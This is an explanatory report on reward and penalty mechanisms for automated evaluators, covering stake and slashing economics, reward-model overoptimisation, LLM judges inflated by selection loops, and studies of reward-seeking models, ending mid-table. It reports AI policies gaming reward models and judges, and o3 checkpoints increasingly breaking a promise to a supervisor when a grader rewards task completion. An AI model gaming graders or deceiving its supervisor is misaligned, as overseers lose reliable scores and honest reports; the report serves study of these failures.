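# Reputation and penalty mechanisms for keeping automated evaluators honest over time

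## What it means to keep an automated evaluator honest

An automated evaluator is a program that scores, ranks, approves or rejects the work of another system. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such programs because a training run or a busy online marketplace produces far more output than people can read. A program has no motives, so calling an evaluator honest means that its verdicts keep matching the quality of the work it judges and that its operator does not distort them. The operator is the person or firm that runs the evaluator and owns any money at risk on its verdicts.

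### The evaluators and what depends on them

To build a reward model, a company that makes a chatbot shows people pairs of answers, records which answer they prefer, and fits a model whose scores predict those choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, so the chatbot learns to write whatever the reward model overrates.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another system's output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of two inputs: the samples to grade, and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. It returns a score for one sample, a preference for two, and a ranking for more. For example, a firm choosing between two versions of its customer-service bot can put the same thousand questions to both, have a judge pick the better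 answer each time, and release the version with more wins.

An automated auditor inspects an artefact, such as a software package, and declares it safe or unsafe. Since February 2026, one has checked the "skills" on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what the agent can do. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub sends it to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where a language model reads the whole package and summarises what the code does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged "benign", attaches a warning to "suspicious" ones and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill later becomes malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the maintainers conceded the scan may still miss a cleverly concealed malicious instruction.

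An evaluator's verdict can also directly determine who receives a payment. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for paying AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A client locks the fee in escrow and a provider submits the work. After that, only the evaluator can mark the job complete, which releases the fee, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before a deadline, the client can reclaim the fee. One developer in the standard's forum discussion tried using a panel of three language models as the evaluator. Two confirmed the work and one found the evidence insufficient. This fell below the panel's threshold for agreement, so the evaluator rejected the job.

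### Three ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is misreporting for gain, where the operator knows the right verdict but reports another, for a bribe or for its own benefit. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* relayed an example in which the provider and the evaluator are the same party using two addresses. The job reaches the "completed" state, the escrow pays out, and the client gets nothing, yet the audit trail looks normal. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain the general problem in *SoK*, a survey of the economic machinery around AI agents. When the record holds only a reference to the work and an approval, it can look the same whether the work is good or worthless.

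An operator may also have no interest in the verdict and want only to save effort. It may promise to run a large model but run a smaller one, or copy others' verdicts. Copying is hard to detect because a copied verdict is as accurate as the original, so checking accuracy won't reveal that the independent second opinion somebody paid for is missing. Substituting a smaller model is easier to detect when the computation is repeatable. In *EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models on other people's machines, verifiers rerun the computation and compare the two outputs byte by byte.

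Evaluators also make errors that nobody intends. LLM judges, for instance, have position bias, meaning that the order in which two answers appear influences which one wins. Such errors might be tolerable if they stayed as rare as they were when the developer first tested the judge, but they tend to become more common once the judge's scores become a target. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

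Picking the top-scoring answer from many amplifies a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wildly overrates one answer in a hundred. Someone who submits a single answer benefits from the flaw 1% of the time. With the same judge, someone who generates a hundred answers and submits the one with the top score benefits 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the hundred is overrated. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it still rises while the true goal stalls or falls. Researchers have measured this divergence in reward models.

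A fine can deter misreporting and effort-saving because whoever chooses them can weigh the profit against the likely loss. An operator cannot choose to avoid a mistake it does not know about, although the prospect of a fine may persuade it to test and update its evaluator more often. Adding more evaluators, each with its own deposit, helps less if they share the same underlying model and so make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues use a standard formula in which *n* evaluators whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. An attacker who finds an input that fools all ten does not need to bribe anyone, so doubling every deposit does not make that attack more expensive.

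### The tools, and where a penalty lands

Most remedies begin with a track record, the stored history of an evaluator's verdicts and how they turned out. This record can be used to compute a trust weight, a number that sets how much the evaluator's next verdict counts. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, applies a typical rule to human auditors that would work the same way for a program. After each vote, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the vote was correct. An auditor at 0.90 drops to 0.81 after one incorrect vote and needs seven correct votes in a row to get back above 0.90. A vote counts as correct if it agrees with the other voters, which doesn't guarantee that it is right.

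A stake is money or tokens that an operator deposits and can lose. Slashing means confiscating some or all of the stake after a verdict turns out to be wrong or dishonest. Gitcoin's *Staking/Slashing* (2026) lists as an advantage that a program on a blockchain can slash a stake without human judgment. It also warns that the conditions for slashing need to be precise, because wrongful slashes destroy trust.

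Slashing takes money from the evaluator's operator. It depends on a human decision, so it works only if the operator cares about the amount and can improve the verdicts.

Cutting an evaluator's trust weight reduces its influence. If the evaluator has drifted, this protects the people who use its verdicts, whether or not anyone is at fault. But the cut requires evidence of drift, and a record of agreement with other evaluators that have drifted the same way doesn't provide any.

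A developer can also penalise an evaluator by training it with lower reward for bad verdicts, which changes the model's parameters. Unlike a fine on its owner, this changes how the evaluator behaves afterwards, but the change depends on what the training signal detects. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) distinguishes such penalties from fixes that leave the weights unchanged, such as output filters, and argues that only training penalties can select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

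Finally, a penalty may exist only in the words of a prompt. An operator can tell a judge in its instructions that it will lose 100 points for each wrong verdict. Nobody loses money, and the model's parameters don't change. The warning is only input text, and the next call has no record of the score unless someone includes it in the prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether the warning improves the verdicts, because we can't infer this from the economics of deposits.

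### How large a stake has to be

For penalties on money there is a simple calculation. Let a false verdict bring the operator a gain *g* if nobody notices. Let a check catch it with probability *p*, in which case the operator forfeits the gain and loses a stake *S*. Compared with honest reporting, the expected profit from the false verdict is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*

and this is negative exactly when

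*S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) derives the condition for companies that file false supply-chain records, and *EigenAI* uses the same condition for operators who skip the computation they promised. With a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of detection, the stake has to exceed 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 190, nineteen times the gain.

The derivation assumes that the cheat returns the gain when a check catches the lie. Often this will not happen, because the payment has cleared or the bad package is already on users' machines. The expected profit is then *g* − *pS*, so the stake must exceed *g*/*p*, here 200. This is always *g* more than the earlier answer, which matters little when checks are rare but doubles the stake from 10 to 20 when checks catch half of all lies. Cochinescu treats the larger figure, *g*/*p*, as the prudent target. If an attacker must buy approval from all *t*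 evaluators, Sun and colleagues find that each evaluator needs a deposit above *g*/(*tp*), or about 67 for three evaluators, provided that the confiscated money does not return to the attackers.

Both versions describe a single lie by an operator who cares only about the average outcome. Habitual cheating is easier to deter. An operator who runs a cheap model on every job, with a 5% chance of being caught each time, has a 95% chance of being caught within 60 jobs. An operator who lies only on the one job where *g* is large still has a 95% chance of getting away with it.

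Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on *p*, the probability of detection, which is usually the number that people know least about. It varies with the kind of cheating and the level of verification. *AgentCity* (2026), a governance design for economies of AI agents, estimates it separately for each combination, and its estimates for manipulation of timing range from about zero to above 0.9. Cochinescu's system catches parties who contradict themselves, so a party that lies consistently has a *p* of zero, and no finite stake deters it. Sun and colleagues point out that for subjective tasks there may be no evidence that could prove a verdict false. Checking also takes effort, and Cochinescu expects too little of it where only the first person to report a fault collects the reward.

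Future income can replace part of the deposit. An operator who expects years of paid work from a good reputation loses that work if a check exposes it. *AME* (2026), a framework for paying contributors in AI markets, shows that the required stake shrinks as this loss grows, until even a small stake suffices. The argument fails for newcomers. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt an evaluator without a deposit for no more than its future participation is worth, and a new identity has little future income to lose even when its current job is very valuable.

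### Why a large stake drives out honest evaluators

So far the obvious advice would be to set the stake enormously high. The trouble is that honest evaluators make mistakes. Take one that gives the right verdict with probability *a*, earns a reward *R* when it is right and loses a slash *S* when it is wrong. Its expected income per verdict is *aR* − (1 − *a*)*S*, so it makes money only if

*a* > *S*/(*R* + *S*).

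To make money, an evaluator has to be right more than two thirds of the time if the slash is twice the reward, and more than 95% of the time if it is twenty times the reward. Few evaluators are that accurate on hard cases. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that auditors who were right 80% of the time lost money once the slash reached four times the base reward.

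This formula assumes that every honest mistake is slashed. *TRUST* has a more general form, in which a wrong vote is slashed only with some probability and otherwise earns nothing. With a gain from cheating of 10 and a reward of 1 per correct verdict, the deterrence and break-even conditions together give the following.

| Chance that a check catches a false verdict | Stake needed to deter a cheat | Break-even accuracy if every honest error costs the stake | Break-even accuracy if honest errors face the same chance |
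|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 40 | 97.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52.6% | 50.0% |

When checks are rare, a stake large enough to deter cheating bankrupts nearly every honest evaluator that sometimes errs. The results in the last column are better for honest evaluators, but they assume that checks catch honest errors no more often than lies. Many systems slash the stake of any evaluator that disagrees with the majority. This rule penalizes a lone honest mistake almost every time, but it never penalizes cheats who form the majority or a mistake that most evaluators share.

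The operator could raise the reward to keep honest evaluators from leaving. With a stake of 190 and every error slashed, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time breaks even at a reward of about 21 per verdict, so someone would have to pay that much each time to prevent a fraud worth 10. Sun and colleagues require that the penalty deter cheating, that honest evaluators still want to take part, and that payments out not exceed payments in. They add that if only wrongful approvals are penalized, an evaluator can protect itself by rejecting anything doubtful, which leaves some good work unpaid.

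Lowering *g* helps, for example by splitting a large job into small ones with separate evaluators. Raising *p* also helps, but it requires outside checks, meaning evidence about a verdict that does not come from the evaluators, and these cost money. Going from a 5% to a 50% chance of detection cuts the necessary stake from 190 to 10, and it is the only change in the table that makes things both harder for a cheating evaluator and easier for an honest one.

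## Reward models that are optimised against again and again

Reward models probably come under more pressure than any other automated evaluator in use, because a single training run adjusts the chatbot thousands of times to raise the score the reward model gives it. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model's scores derive from people's choices.

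### How choices between answers become a score

Developers usually turn people's choices between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write *R*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₀ to answer *y*₁ as

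1 / (1 + exp(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₀)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of text. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Researchers therefore have to fix a zero point before comparing two reward models. The data don't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the set, so those scores depend on how the model generalises.

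Researchers call the chatbot in training the policy. Developers start from a copy that already follows instructions and train it to maximise the score minus a penalty:

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy now writes answer *y*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy now writes an answer twenty times as often as at the start, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

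Averaging that logarithm over the policy's own answers gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero for an unchanged policy. If the policy originally gave a particular answer once in a thousand times and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Developers use the penalty to keep the policy's answers similar to those they used to train the reward model.

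### How true quality rises and then falls

By 2022 researchers had often seen policies exploit a reward model, but they had rarely measured the effect carefully, because doing so takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold scores of the policy's answers.

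They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy alone, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence follows directly from *n*: it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

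reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

In these formulas, α describes the early gain and β the decline that eventually overtakes it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero, which gives *d* = α/(2β) and a gold score of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not measured ones, the peak is at *d* = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers.

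| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of this table, so anyone looking only at that score would conclude that 60,000 answers are better than 147.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives fitted and extrapolated worse.

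Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well.

The pattern is much messier on single questions. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, so a developer who reads a handful of transcripts could easily miss it.

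Larger reward models overoptimised less, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large reward models did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

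At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, a policy trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which a developer can achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

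Because the gold model is not a person, these curves measure only how far a proxy departs from the labels it was trained on. They do not include any additional gap between those labels and what people want.

### Why the score and the goal part ways

Part of the gap is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both with a bell-shaped distribution and an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score *s* then has an expected true quality of

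*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality varies three times as much as error, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart. It makes the proxy too optimistic, but it never turns improvement into decline, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. The peaks in the gold curves therefore need some other explanation.

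Gao and colleagues attribute the declines in answer quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, which happens when optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the reward model has learned to score. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well after extra length stops helping. On this reading, the β term measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why it shrinks as reward models grow.

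Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a decline can also occur without unfamiliar situations. They studied small simulated environments with a finite number of states and actions. They described a policy by a list of numbers that give how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All possible lists together form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The disagreement between a proxy and the true goal is the angle between their directions.

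A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north-east as possible but has a compass that only shows north. North is the proxy and north-east is the goal, so the two are 45 degrees apart. Walking north makes progress on both until the walker reaches a fence that runs west-north-west. Each metre along the fence then gains 0.38 metres northward but loses 0.38 metres of progress north-east. The angle between proxy and goal is the same throughout, but following the compass only sets the walker back once the fence blocks the way north.

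This picture leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and goal is known to be at most θ, optimisation should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ, or sin θ times the proxy's magnitude if that isn't 1. For a proxy of magnitude 1, a step at an angle φ to the proxy direction gains cos φ per unit of distance. This falls below sin θ when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, and the step could then hurt some goal within the allowed range. With θ = 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. The walker gains 1 per metre in the open field and 0.38 along the fence, so the walker should stop at the fence. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction of fastest improvement, gains less per unit of distance after each turn, so further steps become riskier as training goes on.

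True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst goal within the angle θ and the actual goal is usually less adverse. The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues had generated both reward functions and could compute the angle, whereas a developer would have to estimate it by paying for expert judgments on a sample. If the estimate is too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the fall.

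A further complication arises when errors can be very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi about whether the goal or the error (the proxy minus the goal) has the heavier tail, meaning that its extreme values are less rare.

Suppose, for example, that quality follows a bell curve and errors follow a power law in which an error ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. One answer in a hundred has an error above 1, one in ten thousand has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. For quality, the corresponding thresholds are only 2.3, 3.7 and 4.8 standard deviations above average. The top-scoring answer out of a hundred is usually good, but out of a million it is almost certainly the one with the largest error, and its quality is about average.

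Maier and colleagues call Goodhart's law benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so optimising the proxy keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring cases shrinks to zero (weak Goodhart) and can then turn negative (strong Goodhart), so that further optimisation does damage. Quality falls below where it started only if large errors coincide with poor work, as when the text that fools the reward model also spoils the answer.

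Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which would require a mathematical description of the true goal. The theorems hold for particular families of distributions, so whether real reward models fall into the strong regime is still an empirical question. Karwowski and colleagues could compute a safe stopping point partly because errors in a finite environment are bounded.

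Even so, the tail argument implies that an operator who wants to know how well a reward model will hold up under optimisation learns more from outside checks on its highest-scoring answers than from the same number of checks on random ones. In the example above, a test on two hundred typical answers would find about two errors larger than 1 and almost certainly none larger than 10, so the reward model would look fine.

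### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a reward model fails on answers it hasn't seen, the natural remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. Developers call this iterated RLHF, and it is common in industry. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its benefit. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance *d*, the final gold score is

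*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

so the gain over a single run is β*d* log *k*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a single run to *d* = 7.4 ends at a gold score of zero, while four rounds over the same distance end at about 5.1. That is almost four times the best score a single run can reach. The prediction is so generous because it assumes that α and β stay the same, which means that every round improves the policy as much as the first one did.

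Wolf and colleagues tested the procedure without these assumptions. They also used a fixed gold model in place of people, this time with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every variant eight times with different random seeds and measured the results on 2,000 unseen instructions. They set the KL penalty so low (β = 0.0001) that a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, which let the policies overoptimise.

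Anyone who runs several rounds must decide what to carry over from each round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options for three such decisions.

| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data for the new reward model | Newest round only; all rounds together; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round | All rounds together gave the highest gold scores |
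| Scores to optimise | Newest reward model; average or minimum over all reward models so far; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final parameters | The original policy was the most reliable |

Retraining the reward model helped. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy still had a positive gold score at that divergence, regardless of which data the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round.

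But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every combination of choices. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not just the averages. In every round, the two distributions diverged again whenever the policy moved well beyond the answers in the latest data.

Starting each round from the previous policy worked badly because the policy kept the flaws it had already learned. After two rounds of overoptimisation, its average gold score never rose above zero again, even though the reward model had improved in the meantime. Blending parameters did better and improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that the distances from successive rounds add up. They do when each round continues from the last, which is the setting where Wolf and colleagues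 saw the poorest results. Starting over is safer but limits how far the policy can improve.

The choice of data is the most interesting of the three for anyone who keeps track records. A reward model trained on comparisons from all rounds beat one trained only on the newest round, even though the old comparisons concern answers that the current policy no longer writes. The difference was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats, and the same ranking had already appeared in the second round.

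Much of the advantage probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round the full collection was four times as large as the newest batch, and a batch-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Wolf and colleagues make the same connection, citing the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. Still, the old comparisons did no harm, and discarding them saved only computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An operator who updates an evaluator has good reason to keep the cases that exposed earlier versions' mistakes.

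With larger reward models, keeping the old models partly substituted for keeping the old data. When Wolf and colleagues used reward models with 160 million parameters, optimising the average or the minimum over all past models came close to the result from pooled data by the fourth round. The policy then has to score well on all of them. But every reward model has to run on every answer, which shifts computation from training the evaluator to using it.

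Wolf and colleagues discuss whether further rounds would eventually produce a reward model that nobody needs to retrain, using a concept from the theory of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising against it and then retraining on the resulting answers gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach such a point quickly if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight shift in scores can make a very different policy optimal. Retraining may still reach a stable point, but the guarantee no longer applies.

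The experimental conditions also favoured retraining, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition in every round, however strange the answers became, and its standards never changed. People may tire, or prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, and each new reward model then learns their errors. The improvement over the rounds came from fresh outside evidence, which retraining a reward model on its own verdicts would not supply.

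### When the policy learns what its grader wants

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, but thought the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do this. More recent models sometimes write in their reasoning about how a program will grade them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such models act on what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They call this reward-seeking. Their term "grader" covers reward models, programs that score models in later tests, and monitors that watch a model in use.

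Ordinary tests can't measure reward-seeking, because as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its reasons. If a researcher states the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may detect the test and behave as the researcher seems to want.

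Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each side likes and never how an AI model responds, so the model can't just imitate an example. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses a given style, the measure of reward-seeking is

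*R*(grader prefers it, users oppose it) − *R*(users prefer it, grader opposes it)

The documents must set the two sides against each other because a model's belief about what one side wants can change its belief about what the other wants. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues included only one side in the documents and used a model known to follow the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style, the model inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and it adopted the style. They tested the final method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

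They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew on average as training went on. The balance between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

The clearest example is a task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. When its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who value honesty, an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time and a late one 87%. When the documents said the opposite, the rates were 24% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The individual percentages call for some caution, because both versions of the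 documents made the early checkpoint more honest than it had been before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty has this effect by itself.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, before and after other researchers had trained it to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 points. A flawed grader that rewards cheating may therefore make a model more attentive to graders in general, as well as teaching it the particular trick.

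It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project and doesn't refute the measurements on o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking in every model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming tasks they tested, where the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

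Researchers have begun to work out when training would favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a toy model, classes each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not and derives something close to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In that equation, the share *p* of a strategy grows at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) times its advantage in reward. A rare strategy with an advantage spreads slowly at first and then quickly, while one with no advantage doesn't spread. Reward-seeking could get its advantage from a grader's mistakes, because an attempt aimed at the grader can collect points that honest work misses.

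*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces such sketches with Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research argues that addressing the root cause requires developers to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

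A developer can expect less from retraining the reward model if the policy is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that correcting a reward-seeking model may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards, not its tendency to follow the grader. The new reward model would then remove the known exploits, and the policy's gold score would rise, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But the policy would behave well only where it expected the new grader to score it. Detecting this requires an outside check that measures behaviour the policy doesn't connect with any grader, which is harder than collecting another batch of preferences.

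## LLM judges gamed by ordinary selection

A system can exploit an LLM judge even if it has no information about the judge and nobody intends an attack. Any loop that generates many outputs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and builds on them will also keep outputs that the judge overrates. Developers routinely run such loops to improve prompts, agents and models.

### A pass rate that rises without better answers

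Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a loop of this kind with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each iteration, the same model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and scored them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same problem. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

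Zhou counted correct answers by checking each answer against a known solution that the judge never saw. In a control run, Zhou based rewards on this check instead of the judge's verdicts. The pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by three percentage points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts and not from the training method.

Training had changed the wrong answers. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards, although the number of wrong answers stayed about the same. The later ones tended to be shorter and cleanly structured, with faulty arithmetic. When Google's Gemma 3 acted as both policy and judge, however, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two.

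A judge can be gamed even when it is separate from the model it grades. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small policies against separate judges whose parameters never changed. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than four points, while the judges accepted a growing share of answers. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% as the judge's acceptance rate reached 100%. Part of the missing improvement was due to the policies rather than the judges, because the smaller policy gained little even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. The larger one gained five points that way.

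The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Similar results exist for tasks with no answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against judges that do not reason before scoring earned higher and higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. The pattern is much like the reward-model curves of Gao and colleagues.

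### Why a judge rewards plausible answers

An LLM judge without an answer key sees only a question and a proposed answer. It could solve the problem itself and compare, but it doesn't have to. Zhou argues that its verdict therefore depends on how plausible the answer looks. This works tolerably on ordinary answers, because correct ones usually look plausible, but selecting answers by the judge's verdict also favours wrong ones that look plausible.

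Simple arithmetic limits the damage. Suppose that a share *c* of the answers are correct, and that the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of the correct ones. Its pass rate is

*c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f*

and the pass rate exceeds true accuracy by

(1 − *c*)*f* − *cm*

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, this gap cannot exceed 1 − *c*, the share of wrong answers. In Zhou's main experiment the limit was 79 points, and training produced a gap of 74.

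The limit holds for any judge, so the interesting finding is how close training came to it. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without step-by-step reasoning. On a related set of problems where the model could reason, it got 84% right and the gap was 9 of a possible 16 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly too few answers. A judge can therefore look sound on work the policy does well but fail at the edge of the policy's ability, where developers most want a reliable score.

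### Errors that other judges share

Zhou also showed the policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the share they accepted in one run on the full test set.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
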